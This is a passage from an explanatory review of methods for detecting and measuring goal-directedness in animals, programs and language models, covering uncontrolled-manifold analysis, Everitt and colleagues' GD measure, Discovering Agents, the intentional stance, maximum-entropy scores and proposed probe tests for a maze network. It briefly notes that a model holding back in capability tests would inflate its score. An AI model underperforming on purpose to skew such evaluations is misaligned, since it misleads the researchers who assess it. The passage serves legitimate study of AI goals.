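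They derived the principle mathematically for a broad class of controllers and then simulated particular tasks. In one, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied considerably. In another, only the midpoint between them had to end up at zero, and the midpoint varied less than the distance between the points. These tasks correspond to the two finger hypotheses, a constant difference and a constant total. In a third task, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a final one. Its path varied least at the targets, and even less at a target that the researchers made smaller. An observer can therefore also use variation to find when a system has to achieve an intermediate result.

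These simulations weaken one inference from Bernstein's recordings. The finger rule contains the required total, 10, but no planned force for either finger and no prediction of what the total will feel like. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that a system corrects errors in the total, but not that it forms a model of the required future. (Todorov and Jordan's full controllers do estimate the current state from delayed and noisy signals, which is a different job from representing the goal.)

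### What a test on a network would need

Todorov and Jordan calculated their controllers from cost functions they had written themselves, so they knew each goal in advance. With a trained network, researchers want to find the goal. One advantage of the uncontrolled manifold method here is that it doesn't require them to work out the best action, unlike measures that compare a system's actions with an optimal policy.

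The network would need a body with more degrees of freedom than its task requires, such as a simulated arm with seven joints that has learned to touch a block. The joints all rotate, so researchers could measure them in the same units, and the simulator could calculate how each one moves the fingertip. A program that moves through a maze one square at a time is a poor candidate, because "up" and "left" are not quantities with a variance.

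Researchers would also have to add random pushes to the arm, equally strong at every joint. Without them, a network with no randomness would repeat the same movement exactly from the same starting position, leaving nothing to correct. They should also switch off any randomness in the network's own choice of actions. Some training methods adjust this randomness, so a network could learn to be random only where it does no harm, which would produce a high ratio without any correction.

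Researchers could check for mechanical effects by recording the network's commands during an undisturbed run, then replaying them under the same pushes with the network disconnected. If the ratio stayed as high, the arm's mechanics would explain it. They could also hide the arm's position from the network while it still controlled the arm, which is Powers's step of blocking the sensor.

Finally, the block would have to move, like the target in the maze. If it stayed still, researchers couldn't tell whether the network controlled the distance from the fingertip to the block or the position of the fingertip on the table.

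## How do behavioural and intentional-stance definitions detect goals?

When researchers can work out the best action, they can test for a goal more directly than with the uncontrolled manifold method, by comparing what a system does with what a perfect pursuer of the goal would do. Arghal and colleagues did this with their language model in the grid, using a search algorithm to find the shortest routes to the target and counting how often the model's move was among the best available. The share of such moves fell steadily as the grids became larger and the walls denser.

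This share was lower in the large maze than in the small one, probably because the large maze was harder and not because the model was less directed at the target. A system can also match the best policy by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as effectively as anything could, but it has no goal. A behavioural definition therefore has to include systems that pursue a goal badly and exclude those that produce an outcome by luck.

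### Correcting for ability

One way to allow for weak ability is to compare a system with its own best performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal. In simplified notation, their measure is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

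Each R is an average score on a task. R_actual is the system's score, R_random is the score from random actions, and R_able is the best score that any policy with the same ability could reach. A GD of 1 means the system makes full use of its ability, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

R_able is difficult to find. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. The available blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked. Each measurement contained a random error, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height, and the researchers told the model that repeated measurements would help. In a separate test, they asked the same model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They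 then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this kind to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers was R_able.

With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. Suppose a model's towers average 16.5 centimetres. If its errors in the separate test were small enough that it could have averaged 17.3, its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65. If its errors were so large that it could not have averaged more than 16.5, its GD is 1.

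In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while the researchers replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last, it also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task and subtask.

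Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were too uncertain to rule out that they had reached it. Models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be.

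Models that performed well were not always highly goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

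The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of persistence, in which a tower fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model. But the scores depend on the assumption that a model makes a full effort in the small separate tests. If it holds back there too, R_able is too low and GD too high.

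The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that takes one measurement per block might be pursuing those goals effectively. A low score is therefore not evidence that a system has no goals, and researchers cannot use the formula to discover a goal they have not already specified as R.

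### Would the system act differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

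0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the researchers change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two chances swap, so a mouse whose goal is the cheese should start choosing left once it has learned about the ice. It should also switch if the researchers instead leave the ice as it was and usually put the cheese on the left. A mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right would not switch in either case.

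Such experiments can also separate ends from means. Suppose the researchers give the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice. If it continues to adapt, position must matter to it for some other reason.

Arghal and colleagues' grids provide a rough version of this test. When a locked door blocked the way to the target, their language model picked up the key in every run. Without the door, it usually left the key alone, so the key was mostly a means of reaching the target. But in a grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. This is further evidence that keys also had some attraction of their own.

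The contingency test for rats works on the same principle, since it changes what pressing a lever achieves. In both tests, the system must have a chance to learn about the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, although it steers by feedback and so meets the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

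Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally is not, because its connections no longer change. But this depends on whether a finished network can receive information about a change without retraining. They note that an experimenter can tell a person what has changed. An experimenter could also state in a language model's prompt that "up" and "down" have swapped places. If the model then reversed its moves, it would pass the test with its connections unchanged.

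Kenton and colleagues turned the criterion into a procedure and proved that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it, which few real systems do. The procedure can also fail when two agents share a goal. If a robot helps a person achieve what the person wants, for example, the procedure detects one agent instead of two.

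The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the procedure will identify position as the goal. Powers's test and the uncontrolled manifold method have a similar problem, since they can find only the variables that an observer thinks of.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he compared this method with two others. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the object will work as its designer intended, which is how most people can predict when an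 alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip.

An observer who takes the intentional stance proceeds in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

For example, a player might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight, because the computer "knows" that taking it would lose a rook and "wants" to avoid that. The player can make this prediction without knowing anything about the computer's program.

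Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is stronger than calling the strategy a useful shortcut, which many people would accept. On this view, having beliefs and desires amounts to being predictable in this way, and the same applies to goals. In the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he adds that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards".

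Whether the intentional strategy successfully predicts a system's behaviour is a matter of fact, so goals are still objective on this view. Dennett compares the strategy with astrology. If horoscopes reliably predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but there are none, because horoscopes don't work. He likewise regards belief as objective, but thinks an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional strategy and seeing how well it works.

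However, the intentional strategy works to some extent for almost anything. Dennett's examples include apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning that "wants" to find the best way to the ground. He requires the strategy to predict a system's behaviour reliably and "voluminously", but this leaves open how much prediction is enough.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that someone could say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this would not explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict the whole path. To detect a goal, an observer should therefore ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a mechanical rule does.

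### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Each kind of description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If the observer starts by considering the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

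They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. If it was an agent, it had one of four possible goals, one for each balloon, with an allowance for mistakes. They averaged over all the rules for the device and all the goals for the agent.

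The table shows their results as negative logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by an indirect route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
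| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of x between the two numbers corresponds to odds of eˣ to 1. For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent. The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but its odds in favour of the agent are about 98,000 to 1. An inefficient pursuit can therefore be strong evidence of a goal if it is long and the goal is hard to reach. The method has no third category, so it gives random movement a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, even though neither explanation predicts it well.

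The result can also depend on what the observer means by an agent. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.49, where lower is better. The agent explanation scored 30.30 with occasional changes of goal allowed, but 92.14 with a single fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and assumptions.

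The same comparison makes the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. But a purely reactive network can count as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network can choose moves in the board game Go without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of connection strengths, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

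Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only a single two-way choice, its behaviour is already too simple for mentioning a goal to shorten the description. They also object that because the method uses only what a system actually does, it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

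*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the idea that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether such interpretations can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, whether or not it is one.

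### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two classes with a continuous score. The score is defined relative to a utility function U, which assigns higher numbers to more desirable outcomes. A system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising U" predicts its decisions better than random guessing does.

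To make predictions from this hypothesis, they have to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name "maximum entropy".) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it serves U. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

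π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers every available option d′. When β is 0, the policy is random, and as β rises, it chooses the best option more and more often. For problems of this kind, the score of an actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum is over all decisions, and n is the number of options at each. The score is therefore the best average improvement over random guessing, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

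Suppose a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 90 per cent of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The hypothesis predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. The prediction fits best when this probability is 0.9, which makes β equal to ln 3, or about 1.10.
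3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.
4. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693.
5. The score is −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats.

The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. One run of the 90 per cent mouse provides little evidence, but 20 runs would typically favour the goal-directed policy by about 1,600 to 1.

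A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, with a negative β, because it avoids the cheese as consistently as the other mouse approaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish the two cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a perfect mouse facing three two-way choices would score 2.08. A score of 0.69 can therefore mean perfect pursuit of a goal in one task and weak pursuit in another.

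The score does not correct for ability either. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the right way only 60 per cent of the time, however hungry it is, and its score would be 0.02. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues class the measure, which Everitt helped to develop, among those that fail to separate goals from capabilities.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure has an advantage over Everitt and colleagues' because researchers can use it to find a goal they do not already know. They search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. As they extended the target from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the official reward fell, because more policies could do well by luck, but the highest score from the search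 stayed high. The program always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

An unrestricted search would find a goal in any system. If the utility function U rewards exactly the actions a system took, any policy without randomness receives the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goals over outcomes instead of actions. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

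They also proved that if decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as the score for the later one. For example, if the mouse can eat the cheese only by reaching its square, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards reaching the square as towards eating. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome, but they can't use the score to tell which of the two outcomes is the mouse's actual goal.

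Kenton and colleagues' experiments can distinguish a goal of reaching the square from a goal of reaching the cheese, because they break the link between the two. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work combine their measure with such changes to the environment, which might also separate true goals from those that merely fit the situations observed so far. But they criticise Kenton and colleagues for requiring researchers to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" without defining what a mechanism is. In the simpler two-way choice, Kenton and colleagues' method counts the mouse as an agent only if researchers add these labels, although the system is essentially the same. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same score with or without the labels.

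### Does the mouse really have a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of this kind measures an objective property of a system. They begin by altering the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so its behaviour is both random and the best it can do. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

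MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may answer the stone example, but they think the black hole example depends on how one describes the problem, since the mouse's choices lead to different positions along the way. The proof extends to the black hole if U depends only on where the mouse ends up. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random of them is random guessing. The hypothesis therefore can't predict better than guessing, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does.

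MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, so the mouse may still want to reach the black hole even though it scores zero. Its behaviour here provides no evidence either way. A researcher could get some by adding an escape route and seeing whether the mouse takes it.

Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined for the stone. Its actual score, the random score and the best score within its ability are all equal, so GD is zero divided by zero. The task therefore cannot measure the stone's goal-directedness, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the formula's correction for ability might also handle these cases.

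A more serious objection is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not want cheese it can't eat until tomorrow. Adding a condition to any goal produces a narrower one, and both may fit everything the mouse has done. Researchers can distinguish particular pairs of goals, for example by swapping the piece of cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but they can never test every pair.

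Some of these questions may have no answer, because the goal itself is not that precise. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. He thinks language often forces people to express desires more specific than the ones they had. If human goals are imprecise, a method shouldn't have to find precise ones in a mouse or a network. Researchers still need to distinguish between goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour.

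The third difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard raise is that real systems interact. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away, it has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. Researchers can look for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its policy alone, but the work of finding one grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

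This is an obstacle to measuring goals in AI systems that interact with people and with one another. But a quantity can exist even if it is hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard warn against concluding that something is absent because it hasn't been measured. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, researchers can treat it as part of the environment and calculate the first mouse's score as before, but this fails once both mice adapt.

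Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that measures of goal-directedness describe only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that nothing in the mouse's behaviour determines which outcomes to consider or which rival explanation to use. But once researchers have made those choices, the score of 0.37 depends only on what the mouse does. Orseau and colleagues openly accept this kind of dependence on the observer. Dennett also accepts it, while holding that predictive success is objective.

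The practical disagreement is smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They don't object to using such measures as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch how the systems' behaviour develops. They acknowledge that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI. An observer would still have to decide which patterns of behaviour to look for.

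### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a system that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of causes and effects. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watched the system. The observer knows how often each outcome followed each action there, but cannot see the internal model.

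In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and aims for as many recoveries as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, whom neither the system nor the observer can tell apart in advance. Two types have good blood pressure. The observer then wants to know which treatment the system would choose if all patients also took a second drug that gave them good blood pressure. Two internal models agree about everything seen so far:

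| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug? | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug, model 1 | Recovers with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | no | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | no | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | yes | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | no | neither | B only | A only |
| Total for A | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
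| Total for B | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A system with model 1 would choose B for patients on the drug, and a system with model 2 would choose A. No amount of data from patients not on the drug could show which model a system has.

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out an action. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out A if B would do better even under the least favourable assumptions. This means assuming that every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes would fail to recover with B and would recover with A:

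P_B(good pressure and recovery) > P_A(good pressure and recovery) + P_A(poor pressure)

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. The same calculation doesn't rule out B either. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure, and 80 per cent of all patients had good pressure and recovered with B, compared with 30 per cent with A. Then 0.8 would exceed 0.3 + 0.1, and the observer could be certain that the system would not choose A. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

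This result also affects the intentional stance. Among patients without the drug, an observer who attributes model 1 to the system predicts its choices as well as one who attributes model 2. If having a belief amounts to being successfully predicted by someone who attributes it, the observers must include predictions about new situations, which they cannot check against old data.

Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to an observer who has data from one environment and wants to predict an agent's behaviour in another. Researchers could check such predictions by running the experiment in the second environment. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers who can design new environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. That result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, acts optimally and adapts perfectly to every change. Arghal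 and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions, and partly for this reason they also examined the model's internal activations.

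## What tests for a trained network follow from the two Russian theories?

Anokhin's and Bernstein's theories suggest looking inside a network for a model of a result formed before the result occurs, and for a comparison of that model with what then happens. Anokhin never settled what form the acceptor takes, so programmers who turned his theory into code made different choices.

### Programs built on functional systems

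Red'ko and colleagues designed a control system for a simulated animal with needs such as energy and security. Each functional system contains two small neural networks. One, the model, predicts situations. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. They work in a cycle:

1. The model predicts the situation that each possible action would produce.
2. The critic gives each predicted situation a value.
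3. The system usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.
4. The system compares the actual new situation, S, with the predicted one, S′, and adjusts the model to make the error smaller.
5. The system also adjusts the critic if the reward and the value of the new situation differ from the critic's earlier estimate.

If the difference between S and S′ exceeds a set threshold, ε rises and the simulated animal tries many random actions. This is a simple version of Anokhin's orienting reaction.

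The acceptor in this design is S′, the prediction for the chosen action. Suppose the simulated animal predicts bread and finds meat. The error is large, so a random search begins, even if the critic values meat more than bread. The design separates prediction from value, which Anokhin's acceptor did not, but a pleasant surprise still starts the same search as a failure. Red'ko and colleagues reported no simulations of this design. They suggested that a later version could include a reference model, which would supply a required value as Powers's reference signal does. *Project animat brain*, which continues this line of work, pairs the predicting model with a second network, the Actor, that forms chains of actions.

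Sorokin and Burtsev (2016), in *FSNet learning in partially-observable stochastic environments*, tested a program made of small units, each of which stores an action and a prediction. After every action, the program checks what kind of world it is in, and it can switch quickly to an alternative action. They tested it on grids of up to 400 squares and on other kinds of network. A quarter of the connections between places were always open, and the rest opened and closed at random. The program did equally well whether the connections changed before each attempt or after each action. *Functional Systems Network Outperforms Q-learning in Stochastic Environment* (2016) compares the method with Q-learning, a standard technique that learns a value for each action in each situation. In this method too, the acceptor is a prediction attached to an action, while the reward determines which place is the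 goal.

A group in Novosibirsk around the mathematician Evgenii Vityaev took another approach and expressed the theory in logic. Vityaev and Demin (2018), in *Cognitive architecture based on the functional systems theory*, used a hierarchy of functional systems to control simulated agents looking for food. Demin (2021), in *Deep Learning of Adaptive Control Systems Based on a Logical-Probabilistic Approach*, describes a later version in which the goal G is a list of statements about the agent's sensors that must all be true:

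G = S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ

For an agent that has to eat a certain food, G might be "the food is in my square, and I am eating". The list leaves out every other sensor, so what lies behind the agent while it eats doesn't matter. This solves a problem with Anokhin's demand for an exact match, since a result can vary in every respect that the goal doesn't specify.

Demin's agent moved around a grid of 25 by 25 squares containing three kinds of food. It could eat the second kind only after the first, and the third only after the second. It wasn't given this rule, and none of its sensors showed what it had eaten last. After 2,000 random steps, the program searched its records for events that made success more likely. For example, turning left and stepping onto the third food had led to eating it only about 20 per cent of the time, but always worked if the agent had already eaten the second food, so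 the program made eating the second food a subgoal. Demin reports that the agent reliably found both hidden subgoals and behaved optimally after the 2,000 steps.

Demin's program checks its acceptor, G, after each action. G represents a required result, and separate rules predict what each action will lead to. The program does not check those predictions as it acts, so an unexpected situation affects its behaviour only if a different rule applies there. Anokhin expected a single pattern to specify the required result and detect unexpected outcomes, but Demin's acceptor only specifies the result, and Red'ko and colleagues' only detects unexpected outcomes.

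Vorobiev and Rovbo, in *Analysis of Semantic Probabilistic Inference Control Method in Multiagent Foraging Task*, tested a simplified version of the Novosibirsk method. They left out the subgoals and replaced G with a prediction that the agent would receive a reward of 1. Ten agents searched for 100 pieces of food and could see only the squares next to them. After learning, they moved almost at random until food came into view, and then took it. This policy is essentially reactive even though it came from a method based on Anokhin's theory, which suggests that a program's origins are poor evidence of how it works.

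More recent designs use the acceptor mainly for learning. In *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming* (2022), Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues propose a system that sets an expected result at the start of a task and rewards itself when the acceptor confirms that result, so that it can learn when outside rewards are rare. In one proposed application, a company offers a customer a product, and the acceptor checks whether the customer subscribes.

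Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, treat acceptors as sensors that confirm expectations and add "expectation minus reality" to the signals from which an agent learns. They tested a minimal version on a game in which the agent bounces a ball off a wall. When avoiding failure counted as much as achieving success, learning slowed and in some settings became impossible. It remained stable when success counted for more. The experiment tested how an agent should weigh its needs and did not test whether an acceptor is necessary.

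All these programmers knew where the acceptor was because they had put it there. A network shaped only by training has no variable labelled "goal", and it may not contain a goal variable at all. Researchers could still use the designed programs to check a proposed test, by removing the labels from a working version and seeing whether the test finds the component that the programmer intended as the acceptor.

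### Seven criteria

There appears to be no published study that uses Anokhin's or Bernstein's theory to detect goals in a trained network. The following criteria are therefore a reconstruction. The first six come from the two physiologists' accounts of action, and the seventh comes from research on animal learning:

1. A representation of the result exists before the action.
2. This representation differs from the representation of the present situation.
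3. The system compares the incoming result with it.
4. A match stops the activity, and a mismatch changes it.
5. Editing the representation redirects behaviour.
6. The means vary while the result stays the same.
7. Making the result less valuable weakens the action.

A maze task can show how to test the two theories. At the start of each run, a network briefly sees a map with one square marked with either a coin or a key. After that, it sees only its own square and the squares next to it. It can move, pick up an object, or end the run. During training, it receives a reward if it ends the run holding the object marked on the map.

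### A model before the action

To check whether a network represents the result in advance, researchers can record its activations several steps before it reaches the marked square and train a probe to read from them what the network will find there. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses similar timing to study flies and trained programs. Its probes predicted the direction of a turn from activity between 15 and 8 seconds earlier, and it also examined an untrained network with random connections for comparison. But a turn is an action, so a test for a goal would have to read out the result the turn is meant to produce.

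A probe can also succeed by picking up information already in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) looks for representations of the future in language models. The researchers first planned to read out the final state of a path that the model had not chosen, but in all 300 of their trial worlds this state corresponded to the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Because a system could pass by reading off that number, they switched to a state in the middle of the path. They also insisted on first checking that a model can do the task, but noted that this ability is not evidence of planning.

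In the maze, the map already shows where the coin is. A probe that reads this position from the network's memory shows only that the network has stored the map. A better probe would look for something the network has to compute, such as which walls it will see around it on arrival. If a probe does no better with the trained network's activations than with the map itself or an untrained network's activations, it provides no evidence of an advance model.

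The network must also represent the result differently from the present situation. Vityaev points out that without a criterion for attaining a goal, one might as well assume that it has already been attained. To test for the difference, researchers can vary the result and the present situation separately. As the network moves from square to square, its represented position should change but its represented target should not. If two runs begin on the same square with different marks on the map, the represented target should differ between them but the represented position should not. If the square that the probe identifies as the target is always the next one on the path, the probe has probably found the next move instead.

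### Detecting a comparison

To test for a comparator, researchers would sometimes put a key on a square marked with a coin, and a coin on a square marked with a key. Suppose they record two units just after the network sees the object, with these invented activations:

| Marked on the map | Found | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin | Key | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Key | Coin | 0.1 | 0.7 |
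| Key | Key | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The measure of comparison is a unit's average activation after a mismatch minus its average after a match:

C = (A_coin,key + A_key,coin)/2 − (A_coin,coin + A_key,key)/2

In each label, the first word is the marked object and the second is the object found. C is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for unit A and 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 for unit B. Unit A just responds to keys, but an experimenter who had marked only coins would have thought it the better mismatch detector. Anokhin's bread and meat experiment had the same weakness.

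If the map was always right during training, a wrong object also creates an unfamiliar combination of map and object. Researchers should therefore break some other regularity, for example by changing the colour of the walls that used to surround every coin. A unit that responds just as strongly to this change is detecting unfamiliarity in general, not a missing result.

A comparator like Bernstein's would show up differently, because its output varies with the size of the gap between the current state and the required one. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes a simple designed model in which simulated activity rises as an agent approaches its current goal and falls once it has collected the reward, so the activity amounts to a measure of distance. Researchers could look for a similar signal in the maze network and check whether it jumps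 when they change the represented target while the network stays in the same place. Such a signal might instead estimate how soon the reward will come, like the value a critic assigns, so finding it would not be enough to show that the network compares its current state with a target.

The comparison must then affect behaviour. Many training environments end a run automatically when the system reaches its target, so researchers cannot see whether it would have stopped by itself. The maze network therefore has to end the run itself. If the map marked a coin and researchers give the network a coin halfway through the run, it should finish early. If they give it a key instead, it should carry on. Finishing in both cases would suggest a rule such as "finish when holding anything", and carrying on in both cases would suggest that the network is following a route to the end.

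When the marked coin is missing, the network should do something new. In Red'ko and colleagues' design, its choices would become more random. Researchers could measure this by the entropy of the network's policy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

With four possible moves, the entropy H is 1.39 if all are equally likely, and about 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A network that has learned where else coins tend to be might go straight there after the mismatch, which would keep H low. A network that has no effective response to the mismatch might move at random, which would make H high. Where the network goes after the mismatch and whether it finishes once it finds a coin are therefore more informative than H.

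### Editing the target

Even if a probe reads the target accurately, the network may not use that information. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, in which they replace the activations that represent the coin's position in one run with the corresponding activations from a run in which the coin was elsewhere. If the network uses this representation, it should then head for the other square. If it still goes to the original one, either the representation that the probe found merely accompanies the behaviour, or the network has another copy that the researchers did not change.

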